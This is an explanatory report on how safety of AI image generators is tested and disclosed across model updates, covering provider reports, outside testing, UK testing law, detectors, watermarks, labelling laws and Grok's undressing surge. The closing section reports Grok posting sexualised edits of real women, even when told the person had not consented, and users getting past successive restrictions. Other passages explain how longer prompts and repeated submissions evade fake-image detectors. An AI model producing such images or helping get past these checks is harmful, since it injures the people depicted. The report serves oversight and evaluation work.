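Google began moving its Pics editor to Nano Banana 2.1 on 16 November, and the change could take up to three days to reach everyone (Gangwar, 2026, *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*). During that time, two people using Pics could have had different models. Google then announced its next model on 8 December, promising consistent characters and edits that last over several rounds (Alessio and Segaran, 2026, *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images*).

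### Stability AI, xAI and others

Stability AI publishes an annual transparency report for the whole company. Its report for April 2024 to April 2025 concentrates on child safety and does not compare model versions. The company says it tested all of its models for the ability to produce child sexual abuse material, using prompts for adult nudity as an indicator, and found no problems. It also sent 13 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC).

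A British police unit tried to produce such material with Stable Diffusion 3 before its release and failed. This is better outside testing for this harm than anything in OpenAI's last two cards, because the testers were specialists who did not work for Stability AI. But the report omits the number of attempts. By the 3/n rule, 30 independent failures would be consistent with a success rate of up to 10%, and 3,000 with a rate of up to 0.1%.

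The "0%" for models with problems is also hard to interpret, because Stability AI retrains a model before release if testing reveals a harmful capability, and it does not say whether the figure describes models before or after retraining. The company also reports that its training data contains no abuse material, but it checked only a subset of that data against the industry's lists of known images.

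Some documents are also undated, which makes it hard to tell whether they are current. On one policy page, Stability AI promises watermarks by default in its open image models, but according to the transparency report, the company has not built provenance marks into the images those models generate. The page mentions elections in more than 60 countries "this year", so it probably dates from 2024 and may be out of date. On the same page, the company promises outside testing only "where relevant".

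A search for a safety card from xAI for Grok Imagine, the image generator behind Grok, found only other companies' pages, though xAI may have published one. Cloudflare's developer page, *Grok Imagine Image*, has a short description, sample code, and links to terms and prices, which may be all a business sees when it adds the model to a product. The model's identifier there is "xai/grok-imagine-image", with no version number or date, so xAI could replace the model without changing the name.

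Google's June card includes Google's quality ratings for competing models, including Grok Imagine, Black Forest Labs' Flux 2 Pro and two Chinese models, ByteDance's Seedream and Tencent's Hunyuan. The ratings don't cover what those companies publish about safety, and they don't include Midjourney, so the comparison below leaves out Black Forest Labs, Midjourney and the Chinese developers.

| Document | Version named | Safety compared with previous version | Safety numbers | Outside testing | Known safety failures |
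|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Images 2.5 | Yes | Yes | Percentages by policy | None named | Failure rates |
| Google DeepMind, Nano Banana 2 | Yes | No, only quality | None | None named | None listed |
| Stability AI, 2024–25 | Only Stable Diffusion 3, for the police test | No | Company-wide | British police unit | None reported |
| xAI, Grok Imagine | No safety card found | – | – | – | – |

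In its *MAI Image 2.6 Model Card*, Microsoft states that it wants the model to produce fewer violent, gory or sexual images, even when a user asks for them. An outsider could hold Microsoft to that aim by asking for the rate of such images before and after each update.

### A checklist for release notes

Providers may worry that detailed results would help attackers. This is a good reason to withhold the prompts that got past the safeguards, but totals by type of harm give an attacker little to use. A provider could also share the prompts privately with an outside tester. OpenAI has already published most of the kinds of information described below, though not all in one document.

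1. **What changed, and when?** List changes to the model, filters, policy and features, with the dates on which the rollout began and ended. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for a language model, has a change log, and OpenAI also publishes separate addenda for dated updates to its language models.
2. **How did the old version do on the same test?** Use the same prompts and grader for both versions, and state which filters each one had. If the old version's score differs from the one in its own card, explain why.
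3. **How many?** For each type of harm, give the number of prompts, violating images, blocked images and images that got through. Include the results without filters.
4. **Which prompts got worse?** Report how many were safe before and failed after the update, even if the average improved.
5. **What did the safeguards wrongly block?** Test harmless requests as well as harmful ones.
6. **How accurate is the grader?** Compare its labels with people's, separately for each version and type of harm.
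7. **Who else tested it?** Name the outside testers, or describe them if they need anonymity, and state what access they had, how many attempts they made and whether they saw the final version.
8. **What is still wrong?** List the safety failures that remain, and explain why the provider released the update anyway.

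## What outside testers can check, and what stops them

A provider can truthfully say that outsiders tested a new version whether those testers spent an afternoon typing requests into the finished app or a month examining the model and the company's logs. These kinds of access support different conclusions, and updates make some results outdated much sooner than others.

### Six forms of access

| Access | What a tester can establish | What makes the result stale |
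|---|---|---|
| Public product | What ordinary users could get on the day of the test | Any change, including an unannounced one to a filter |
| Programming interface with a fixed version | How two named versions compare under the same settings | New filters or features behind the same name |
| Filters switched off | What the model draws by itself, and what share of it the safeguards catch | New weights; for the share caught, new filters too |
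| Downloadable weights | The same, with results that anyone can repeat exactly | Nothing, for that file; each new version or altered copy needs its own test |
| Access before release | Whether the candidate has problems that the provider can still fix | Any change between the test and the launch |
| Internal records | How often harm occurs in real use, and what the provider changed and when | Nothing, as evidence about the past; the next update, as a forecast |

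The public product is the right place to check a promise about what users can do, because it includes every safeguard. But the tester sees only a picture or a refusal, and usually can't tell which stage of the system was responsible. On a social network, testers can also count the pictures that users post, as outside groups did with Grok's images on X. These counts measure real use but miss pictures that people kept private.

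A programming interface lets the tester automate thousands of requests to a named version. The name may fix the weights but not the filters, so a filter could change during a test. Running the old and new versions alternately on the same days helps, because a change to a shared filter will then affect both. The tester can also repeat a small control set at the start and end. With 200 borderline requests, about half of them refused, a shift of around ten percentage points in the refusal rate is more than chance would usually produce, though the control set won't show what caused it. TAIRC advises testers to keep results from different effective versions apart, and to admit in print when they don't know why the results differ.

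Only the provider can switch off the filters on a hosted model. If it does, a tester can work out both the model's unsafe score and the filters' recall, but has to trust that the provider disabled every safeguard and served the same weights that customers use. Testers who download the weights avoid this problem, and can confirm that they used the same file by comparing checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Their results are still weak evidence about a company's hosted service built on those weights, since the company adds its own filters and may have trained the model further.

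Outside testers can stop a bad update from reaching anyone only if they have access before release. The British police unit that examined Stable Diffusion 3 had this kind of access. But if the provider retrains the model or loosens a filter after the test but before release, the testers will have examined a version that was never released. They should therefore report which build they tested and whether it was the one released.

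Internal records can show what testers cannot learn by prompting the generator, such as how many people ask for fake nudes of someone they know and how many of them succeed. Regulators and courts can sometimes demand these records, and a provider can show them to an auditor under contract. Other testers rarely see them.

### What providers and outsiders publish

Outsiders publish most of the detailed evaluations, at least on social impacts. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 reports that providers published when they released a model and 248 later sources, 211 of which were written entirely by third parties. Most of the models generate text, but the study includes Stability AI's models.

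The researchers scored the reports on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and sensitive content such as hate speech and violence. A report got 0 if it contained no evaluation of the subject, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly. Reports from providers averaged 0.77, and those from third parties averaged 2.64.

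Part of this gap comes from how the study counted. A provider got a zero for every subject it left out, whereas an outside paper seems to have counted only under the subjects it covered. Academic papers also had to be peer-reviewed to be included, which favours detailed ones. Of the 186 release reports, 125 had nothing on bias. The other 61 averaged about 2.1, based on the study's averages for each sector, which is much closer to the third parties' score. The gap therefore comes more from providers leaving bias out than from their reporting it vaguely. The 0.77 also includes evaluations that providers published later, and the release reports alone average about 0.56.

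Stability AI's eight models averaged 0.48. The company scored 1.5 for environmental costs and 1.0 for financial costs, but only 0.38 for sensitive content and 0.25 each for privacy and unequal performance between groups. It scored zero for bias and for the working conditions of people who label and moderate data. CompVis, the German university group behind the original Stable Diffusion, also scored zero for bias, so anyone who wanted to know how these generators depicted women or minorities had to rely on outsiders. Nine outside evaluations of bias in CompVis's models averaged 2.4.

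These scores measure how detailed a test's documentation is, not how good the test is. A carefully documented test that counted garbled pictures as safe could get a 3. The study left out joint testing by providers and bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute because that testing concerned other dangers, such as biological weapons.

Reuel and colleagues asked ten people, five of whom worked at companies, why the gaps exist. One of the five said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us", and that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. An academic thought companies paid more attention to toxic content because it threatened their reputations. The researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts, so the interviews can't show how common these motives are. But the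 interviewees' accounts fit the written record, in which reporting on bias has declined. Meta, for example, described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest release in the study.

Detailed evidence also tends to arrive late. OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half after the model. On that timetable, results for gpt-image-1.5 would have come out after OpenAI had retired it. Outside researchers who wait for peer review have the same problem. They could publish their counts with the date within days and leave the analysis for the paper.

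Image generators used to get very little attention from safety testers. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations published up to December 2023 and found that the vast majority tested only text. Most also examined outputs without studying how people used the system. Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 have done a lot to fill the gap in image testing. It is harder for outsiders to study how people use the systems, because much of the evidence is in the providers' records.

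### Accounts, terms of service and safe harbours

Terms of service commonly forbid users from bypassing a product's safeguards, which is what adversarial testers try to do. A tester who sends several hundred requests for forged certificates will look much like a forger, and OpenAI suspends some accounts for repeated misuse. A tester suspended halfway through comparing two versions may have results for the old version but none for the new one.

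One proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a promise of protection for people who follow certain rules. Reuel and colleagues point to a 2024 proposal by Longpre and others that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their models in good faith. They also want protection for developers who report their own results honestly, because some developers keep bad results private for fear of lawsuits or damage to their reputations.

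Registration would largely prevent people caught making fake nudes from claiming to be researchers. Testers could give their names, accounts and approximate number of requests beforehand, agree not to circulate harmful pictures, and tell the provider about serious failures before publishing them. The provider would then know who was testing and might treat those accounts differently, so testers should also send some of the same requests from an ordinary account and compare the results. The safe harbour would need to cover that account too, perhaps by letting the tester disclose it afterwards.

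A company's promise binds only that company, so it can't protect a tester from prosecution or from a claim by someone whose photograph was used in the test.

### When the test itself is a crime

Creating child sexual abuse images is a crime in the UK even if a computer generates them. A tester who asks for such an image and gets one has found a serious failure but may have committed an offence. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledges that the law either blocks companies from testing whether a model can produce these images or exposes them to significant legal risk if they try. It describes the same problem for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without consent. As a result, developers can't properly find out when their safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked.

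Testers can use lawful substitutes, as Stability AI did when it tested for adult nudity. In her *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (2025), Rebecca Portnoff of the child-safety organisation Thorn explains that some models can produce abuse images by combining adult sexual content with ordinary pictures of children. A model that can't draw adult nudity is therefore less likely to be able to draw abuse images. But this substitute can't measure how well a filter catches requests for the illegal images themselves, and an update could weaken that filter without changing the results for adult nudity.

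The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to allow direct testing by giving ministers a power to create a "Technology Testing Defence", according to the UK government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Once ministers have made regulations and Parliament has approved them, a minister can authorise particular people or organisations to test. The minister can also attach conditions, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The regulations can make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. The memorandum's definition of testing includes finding out whether a technology could be used to make prohibited images, so it would cover an ordinary image generator as well as one that criminals had adapted.

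The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, but that did not authorise anyone to start testing. Only certain provisions came into force on 29 June, as the law firm DWF explained in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Under section 255 of the Act, most of the others take effect on dates that ministers choose. In August, the official online text still marked the new offence of making or possessing a child abuse image generator as not in force. An organisation that wants to rely on the testing defence needs both the approved regulations and its own authorisation. An evaluator reviewing such a test should ask to see the authorisation and check that it covers the product tested and the dates of testing.

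The new offence includes a defence for Ofcom and anyone helping it with its online safety work. The factsheet links this defence to one in the existing law on abuse images. A specialist working for Ofcom might therefore have firmer legal protection than one working for a university. The police have a separate defence for preventing or investigating crime.

If ministers set up the scheme, they should authorise testers for a whole family of products. Requiring a new application for each version would leave some versions untested, because a provider can release two within a couple of months. Individual authorisations don't need Parliament's approval, so ministers could grant them quickly. They could also authorise a provider to test its own model, which would be useful, but outsiders would still have to rely on the provider's word for the result.

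### Audits and self-reports

Thorn's progress reports are self-reports by AI companies that readers could easily mistake for audits. Thorn and the organisation All Tech Is Human persuaded the companies to adopt a set of child-safety commitments called Safety by Design. The third report, covering November 2024 to January 2025, rates three companies on nine commitments each. The companies filled in a survey, and Thorn sometimes followed up with an interview. The report comes from a respected specialist and contains precise figures, but Portnoff states that Thorn did not confirm, investigate or audit the information.

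Civitai, a website that hosts image models made by other people, reported that it had detected 252,511 prompts that broke its rules on abuse images, or 0.027% of all requests, which implies a total of about 935 million requests. It also found 178 generated abuse images and reported them to NCMEC. Thorn rated Civitai "no current gaps observed" on this commitment, even though Civitai put the accuracy of its image detectors at only 75% to 80%. The rating means only that Civitai said it had the promised safeguards in place, not that they worked well. Nobody can calculate how many abuse images the detectors missed, because the accuracy figure combines results on harmful and harmless images, and harmless ones are far more common.

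An auditor would ask Civitai for its logs, choose a random sample of the pictures its detectors had passed, and have legally authorised people look at them. If they found two abuse images in 10,000, the 178 would be a small fraction of the total. The auditor would also check which detector was running on which dates, since Civitai was working on a new version of its prompt filter.

Self-reports still have some value. A company is unlikely to invent a failure, so admissions of failure are more believable than reports of good results. Metaphysic, which makes AI video tools for film studios, admitted that it had not started regular adversarial testing for child safety. But the larger companies, including OpenAI, Google and Stability AI, agreed to report only once a year, and an image generator can go through several versions in that time.

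Hiring an outside firm does not by itself make a test independent. The provider may choose the testers, pay them, limit what they can examine and decide whether they can publish. A reader should look for the answers to four questions in any audit report:

- Who chose the prompts or the sample of records?
- Could the provider delay or block publication?
- Did payment, or the chance of future work, depend on the result?
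- Did the auditors test the version that people actually used?

Researchers should disclose smaller conflicts too. Reuel and colleagues state that some of them had worked on models or evaluations that their study covered, and that they scored those by the same procedure as the rest.

### The cost of testing every release

Human judgment is the expensive part of an evaluation, so recent audits combine it with ratings from AI models. In Zhu and colleagues' 2026 study of forged records and similar images, AI judges made more than 21,000 ratings, and people rated about 4% of the images to check the AI judges. People did a larger share of the work on the requests, making 3,750 decisions, assuming every reviewer read every draft. This seems a sensible use of their time, because a bad request spoils the results for every generator.

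Other researchers use models to add to people's ideas about what to test. *Bridging the Scale Gap* (2026), which Google DeepMind lists among its publications, starts from adversarial prompts written by people, because automated methods tend to miss harms that depend on culture or context. *Vipera* (2025), a tool for auditors, suggests further things to look for as they sort through a generator's pictures. In an experiment with 24 people experienced in AI auditing, it helped them organise their analysis and consider more varied criteria. People still need to check the final labels with both approaches.

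Suppose an outside tester wants to compare the old and new versions of one hosted generator at each release. The test covers five kinds of harm with 400 adversarial prompts each, enough for a margin of about 0.03 on each unsafe score under the earlier assumptions. Another 400 harmless prompts check for wrong refusals and damaged pictures. With four images per prompt from both versions, that makes

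2,400 prompts × 4 images × 2 versions = 19,200 images

An AI judge labels all the images, and people check a sample to measure the judge's recall. Most of that sample should come from the images the judge passed. For example, suppose the judge flags 320 of the 1,600 images for one kind of harm in one version. People check 100 of the flagged images and find that 90 are unsafe, which suggests that about 288 of the 320 are. They also check 100 of the 1,280 passed images and find that five are unsafe, which suggests that the judge missed about 64. The estimated recall is 288 / (288 + 64), or 82%. But with only five unsafe images found among the 100 passed ones, the true recall could be anywhere from about two-thirds to just over 90%. Checking 400 passed images and finding 20 unsafe would narrow the range to roughly 75% to 88%.

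The tester therefore needs people to check 500 images for each kind of harm in each version, or 5,000 altogether, plus perhaps 200 that each version made from harmless prompts. Three people label each image so that a majority can settle disagreements.

| | One comparison | Nine comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 19,200 | 172,800 |
| Images that people check | 5,400 | 48,600 |
| Human labels | 16,200 | 145,800 |
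| Hours, at ten seconds per label | 45 | 405 |

OpenAI changed its image generator about nine times between March 2025 and November 2026, so checking every change would have taken about nine comparisons. If an image costs five cents and an hour of labelling costs $30, one comparison costs about $2,300, not including the work of writing prompts and analysing results. Any large provider could easily afford this. A university group that followed 11 generators through four updates a year would need about $100,000 a year and people willing to spend around 2,000 hours a year looking at disturbing pictures.

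The tester can save nearly half of this by keeping the images and labels from the previous test and generating new ones only for the new version. But if a filter has changed since then, the old images no longer show what the old version would produce today. The tester can check whether the saved images are still a fair baseline by rerunning the control set on the old version.

A promise that users can't undress a real person in a photograph needs a separate test. Under the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes at least 3,000 attempts with no failures. Thousands of attempts on one photograph would not be independent, so the tester would have to recruit many adults who agree to the use of their pictures, and ask them again if their consent did not cover the next version.

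## Old versions, copies and detectors after an update

An outside tester who keeps up with every release will still miss much of what people are using, because an update rarely replaces everything before it. Pictures made with the old version keep circulating. People who downloaded the old weights keep running them, and so do websites that built a service on them. Software that detects generated pictures may also fail on the new version if it was trained on the old one.

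### Who can still act on an old version

When a provider shuts down a hosted model, every service that depends on it has to switch to another model or close. A shutdown is the closest equivalent to a product recall, but it also destroys evidence. A provider that withdraws a version because it caused harm should keep a working copy, with its filters and settings, so that an expert can later test whether a disputed picture could have come from it.

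The provider of an open-weight model can take down its official copy and publish a warning, but people who want to make nude pictures have reason to keep the old file. Stability AI promises in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* to assess its own models before hosting them and to remove from its platforms models built to produce abuse images, but it can keep those promises only on sites it controls.

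*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, bans the release of systems intended to make child abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a system with another purpose if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Providers must correct misuse that they observe or that others report, but only by measures that are reasonable given how they released the system. The regulation gives open-source releases as an example. An open-weight provider can correct very little after release, so a regulator would probably look mainly at what the provider did before release.

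The ban could also apply to people who modify a model. Under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, someone who fine-tunes an image generator at home uses far too little computation to count as a new provider. The ban has no such threshold, so if that person released the model as an app for undressing photographs, the app's purpose would be enough for the ban to apply. It is less clear whether the ban would apply if the person uploaded only a file of weights, because it covers AI systems and such a file may not be one.

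Most people who modify models have harmless aims, but they still need to repeat the safety tests. Friedrich and colleagues found that a little extra training on attractive, safe pictures made their generator noticeably less safe. Modifiers should also state which version they started from, so that if someone later finds a fault in it, the host can identify the copies that may have inherited it.

Sites that host model weights can remove files that the original provider can't reach. In May 2025 Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, banned models made to depict real people. In July the news site 404 Media reported that users had put more than 5,000 of the banned models on another host, Hugging Face. The ban probably made the models harder for casual users to find, but they remained available. A host can save the checksum of each file it removes and reject identical uploads, and hosts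 could share their lists of checksums. But even a slight change to a file gives it a new checksum, so a host that wants to keep a model out also has to test what images suspicious uploads generate.

### How Stable Diffusion's updates defeated detectors

A fake image detector is a classifier trained on generated images and photographs to tell them apart. It may therefore rely on flaws in those generated images that the next version of the generator doesn't produce.

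Wu and colleagues measured this on the same three versions of Stable Diffusion that they had tested for safety and bias. They trained one detector on 10,000 photographs and 10,000 pictures that version 1.5 made from the photographs' captions. A second, hybrid detector received the caption as well as the picture. They then tested both detectors on pictures that each version made from 1,000 other captions.

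The picture-only detector caught 98.4% of the fakes from version 1.5 but only 36.7% of those from XL. The hybrid detector's rate fell from 96.0% for version 1.5 to 90.8% for version 2.1 and 81.7% for XL. Detectors trained on DALL·E mini did even worse on its successor, DALL·E 2, catching 23.7% of its pictures when they used the picture alone and 41.0% when they also used the caption.

The researchers then retrained both Stable Diffusion detectors on 500 more photographs and 500 pictures that XL had made from their captions.

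| Pictures labelled correctly | Picture only, before | Picture only, after | Hybrid, before | Hybrid, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes from version 1.5 | 98.4% | 79.7% | 96.0% | at least 96.6% |
| Fakes from XL | 36.7% | 96.9% | 81.7% | 96.6% |
| Real photographs | – | 75.0% | – | 92.1% |

Retraining restored the hybrid detector's performance with very little data. The picture-only detector also learned to recognise XL's pictures, but it became worse at recognising those from the old version and labelled a quarter of real photographs as fake. Anyone who retrains a detector should therefore test it again on old fakes and real photographs, especially since people still use the old versions.

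Even the better detector would raise many false alarms in a newsroom. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 pictures sent to an editor are fakes from XL. The retrained hybrid detector would catch about 97 of them, but it would also flag 7.9% of the 9,900 real photographs, or about 782. Only about one in nine flagged pictures would be a fake.

These results probably overstate somewhat how well the detectors work. During training, the researchers saved the copy of each detector that did best on average across the test sets, so the test pictures influenced which copy they tested. The hybrid detector also used the prompt, which people who find a picture online rarely know. They would have to write a description or get another model to write one.

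### Detectors and the generators of 2026

Stable Diffusion XL is now an old model, but detectors still have the same weakness. Leng and colleagues tested four detectors, two of them commercial, on 2,000 pictures from each of seven generators. The detectors generally caught fewer pictures from the multimodal models than from the two Stable Diffusion models. On one set of captions, the open-source detector AIorNot-SigLIP2 caught more than 81% of the pictures from each diffusion model, but 60.0% of those from VILA-U and 47.8% of those from Janus.

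Training on pictures from all seven generators largely closed the gap. When the researchers trained another open-source detector, DE-FAKE, from scratch on 21,000 photographs and 3,000 pictures from each generator, it caught more than 90% of every generator's output. Training on Janus alone gave nearly perfect results for Janus but poor ones for the other models. Builders therefore can't assume that a detector trained on one multimodal model will work on the rest.

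Users can also make pictures harder to detect by writing longer prompts. The researchers added details about the scene to 1,000 short captions in two stages. With the longer prompts, the retrained DE-FAKE caught 79.9% of pictures from the multimodal model TokenFlow, down from 93.4%, so it missed three times as many. Its detection rate fell from 98.2% to 87.7% for VILA-U and stayed at about 99.7% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. People who use chatbots to make pictures often write long requests already. DE-FAKE had learned from pictures made with short captions, so adding pictures from long prompts to its training might help.

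These findings suggest that builders should test a detector at every release and retrain it when the results get worse. A builder who covers 11 generators, each updated four times a year, faces 44 updates a year, or almost one a week. The first check can be small. If a detector catches 95% of 400 pictures from the new version, the margin of error is about two percentage points, small enough to reveal a collapse like the one Wu and colleagues found.

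The researchers could not retrain the commercial detectors because they had no access to the weights. Customers can't retrain them either, so they should ask the seller which generator versions it tested the detector on, when, and how many real photographs the detector wrongly flagged. An overall accuracy figure without version names is of little use after an update.

### Metadata and watermarks

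A provider can make detection easier by marking pictures when it generates them. One such mark is provenance metadata, a record inside the image file that can state which company's system made the picture and when. In the C2PA format, the provider signs the record digitally so that software can detect changes to it. But a screenshot doesn't include the record, and some websites discard metadata when people upload pictures, so a missing record doesn't show that a picture is real.

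An invisible watermark is a pattern of small changes to the pixels that software can find but people can't see. It can survive a screenshot because the screenshot copies the pixels. A good watermark also survives moderate cropping and compression, but it may not survive heavy editing or being redrawn by another image generator. In its card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI calls its watermark "robust" but gives no test results. The card also describes the tool for checking whether a picture came from OpenAI as internal, so it offers outsiders no way to test the claim.

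Watermarks are easier to avoid on open-weight models. If separate software adds the watermark after the model generates an image, anyone running the model can skip that step. A developer can instead train the model to put a watermark in every image. This watermark takes more effort to remove, though further training may still weaken it.

A watermark shows that a system processed a picture, but not that the scene is false. Someone could run a genuine photograph through an AI editor, change almost nothing, and point to the watermark as evidence that the photograph is fake.

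Marks need testing after an update, as safeguards do. OpenAI added transparent backgrounds in August 2026 and animated images in November, and a watermark designed for ordinary still images may not work as well on either. A tester can make 300 images with the new version, take a screenshot of each and run the screenshots through the provider's detection tool. If the tool finds all 300 marks, the miss rate for screenshots is probably below 1%, by the 3/n rule. The tester should repeat this for cropped, compressed and edited copies, and compare the results with the old version's.

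### Labelling laws now in force

The EU's AI Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks on generated pictures. The July amendments gave systems released before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). That extension has now run out. The version OpenAI released in September had to comply from the start.

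California also postponed its law from 1 January to 2 August 2026, according to the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*. China's rules are older than both.

| Place | In force from | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 September 2025 | Generation services and platforms | Visible labels on pictures that could mislead the public; hidden metadata; platforms check uploads |
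| EU | 2 August 2026 | Providers of systems released from that date | Machine-readable marks |
| EU | 2 August 2026 | Organisations that publish deepfakes | Clear labels |
| EU | 2 December 2026 | Providers of older systems | Machine-readable marks |
| California | 2 August 2026 | Providers with over a million monthly users | Hidden marks, an optional visible label, a free detection tool |
| California | 1 January 2027 | Large platforms; hosts of weights | Platforms keep and display provenance data; hosts don't distribute systems that can't add the marks |

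Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) describes the Californian duties for providers, and the legal guide Terms.Law describes the 2027 duties. In China, a user can ask for a picture without the visible label, but the service must keep a record for at least six months.

California's rule for hosts could be the first of these to affect old weights directly. According to National Law Review, it covers websites that offer a generator's source code or weights to Californians for download. In January, hosts may therefore have to consider whether they can still offer models uploaded years ago. The answer will depend largely on how the state treats weights that need additional software to produce marked pictures.

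The EU's rules are more detailed, thanks to a new code that companies can sign to help show compliance. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) generally requires two marks on each picture, signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because neither is reliable enough alone. Signatories must offer a free tool that detects both. If they replace the tool, the new one must still recognise pictures they marked earlier. A company that stops offering its own tool without a replacement must give it to the authorities. This should help someone who finds a fake picture of herself after the provider has withdrawn the version of the generator that made it.

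But she may not be able to tell from the metadata which version that was. The code encourages signatories to record the system's name, the company and the time, but leaves the model's version number optional. Recording the version would take little effort and would help courts and researchers connect a harmful picture to a particular update. Providers should include it, along with the date of the filter settings.

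The code is less demanding for open-weight models. An early draft suggested building marks into the weights during training, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025). The final text only encourages developers to watermark at the model level. For open-source releases, the documentation need only tell users not to remove the metadata.

Signing the code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), but the legal duty applies to providers whether or not they sign. The European Commission (2026) lists OpenAI, Google and Black Forest Labs among the signatories. In September the list did not include Stability AI, Midjourney or xAI.

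### Samples for detector builders

Many pictures will lack marks because they were made with old weights or because someone removed the marks, so detectors that work without marks remain useful. The people who build these detectors need pictures from each new version, and the provider can supply them before anyone else. The provider should give them a sample by the day of release.

Published research gives a rough idea of how many pictures are needed. Leng and colleagues trained DE-FAKE from scratch on 3,000 pictures per generator. Another 400 would allow a separate test, and at five cents a picture the whole set would cost about $170. The set should include pictures made from long and short prompts, the prompts themselves, and edited photographs. Some of the pictures should have no watermark, because a detector trained only on watermarked pictures may learn to recognise the watermark and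 then fail when somebody removes it.

Bontcheva and colleagues already encourage model developers to provide, before release, a way to detect their models' output. They don't ask for samples of that output, and they judged detectors that work without marks "not … mature enough" to meet the legal standard. But those detectors are unlikely to improve if their builders can't start collecting examples until after each launch.

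Providers may object that forgers could use the samples to build their own detector and then adjust pictures until they pass. Once a hosted model is public, though, anyone with an account can make 3,000 pictures, so withholding samples delays honest detector builders but does little to stop a determined forger. The risk is greater before release, and the provider can limit it by sharing samples only with builders it has checked and who agree not to pass them on.

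Unlimited access to a finished detector is more useful to a forger, who can keep submitting altered pictures until the detector labels one as real. The code allows companies to restrict results from detectors that work without marks to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers. That makes repeated attempts harder, but the person in a fake picture may then need an expert to check it. The detector's operator could instead let members of the public check a few pictures a day each, and could look for accounts that keep submitting slightly different copies of the same picture.

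## How companies, regulators and courts responded to Grok's image editing

Grok is a chatbot available on the social network X, on its own website and in an app. In late December 2025, X users began asking it in large numbers to undress women in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Grok's developer, xAI, has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence. Elon Musk's SpaceX owns both that company and X. Authorities in at least nine countries and the European Union responded, with measures ranging from a request to a nationwide block.

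### The change before the surge

Grok has generated images since August 2024. Reports that users were getting it to undress women in photographs down to bikinis or lingerie began in May 2025, about seven months before the surge. A user only had to give Grok a photograph and a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok's account replied publicly with the altered picture.

AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports Virginia's claim that image generation and editing in Grok became available to all users in December 2025. This is the clearest account of what changed, though it comes from one side of a court case. The date fits the flood of sexualised images, but the wider launch may not fully explain it. Grok was already undressing people in May, so the December change probably brought it more users rather than a new ability. Imitation must have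 added to the flood too, because every picture Grok posted showed onlookers what to type. To separate these causes, an investigator would need X's daily count of editing requests before and after the rollout, and the dates of any changes to the model or its filters.

Virginia also blames Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider adds to every conversation. It alleges that these included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage. A provider can change a system prompt, like a filter setting, without retraining the model, so an investigator should ask for every dated version.

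It is still unclear whether X or xAI assessed the risks before the December rollout. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of the three annual reports on systemic risks that X has published under the Act mentioned Grok. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item". X may have an unpublished assessment of the editing feature. UK law requires a risk assessment before a significant change, and Ofcom is investigating whether X complied.

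### What each restriction left open

X and xAI restricted the tool in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | Who could reportedly still make such pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Grok's account on X stopped posting pictures for users who did not pay | Anyone, through X's "Edit image" feature or Grok's website and app |
| 14 January | xAI announced that X users could no longer have Grok put real people in revealing clothing | Verified X users, and anyone using Grok's website or app |
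| By 19 March | Grok's website and app limited their image tool to paying subscribers | Some users, according to reports in June |

The first restriction blocked only one of the four ways to use the tool, and only for people who didn't pay. A tester who checked only Grok's public replies from a free account would have concluded that the problem was fixed.

Two of the three restrictions were paywalls, which don't make a model or its filters any safer. They may still have reduced the number of pictures, because fewer people could use the tool and a payment record makes an abuser easier to trace. But Virginia argues in its lawsuit that the first paywall "simply made that generation profitable".

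The restriction of 14 January was more ambitious because it banned a kind of picture for all users, which also made it easy to test. On 26 January CBS News reported that people could still use Grok to undress people in photographs, both through verified X accounts and on its own website or app. The failures on X are more serious because the announcement was about X.

Reuters journalists found that Grok produced sexualised pictures even when they told it that the person had not consented. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) repeated this finding in October but didn't date the test, so readers can't tell which restrictions were in force at the time. Mentioning the lack of consent makes the test easier to pass, because it gives the system a reason to refuse that a real abuser would leave out. Failing such an easy test is alarming, but a later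 version that passed it might still undress people for users who didn't mention consent.

### Counting the pictures

Outsiders measured the surge in several ways. AI Forensics, a nonprofit in Paris, examined two collections of Grok's output. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, produced the largest estimate.

| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
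|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Requests to Grok during ten minutes on 2 January | 102 attempts to put women in bikinis |
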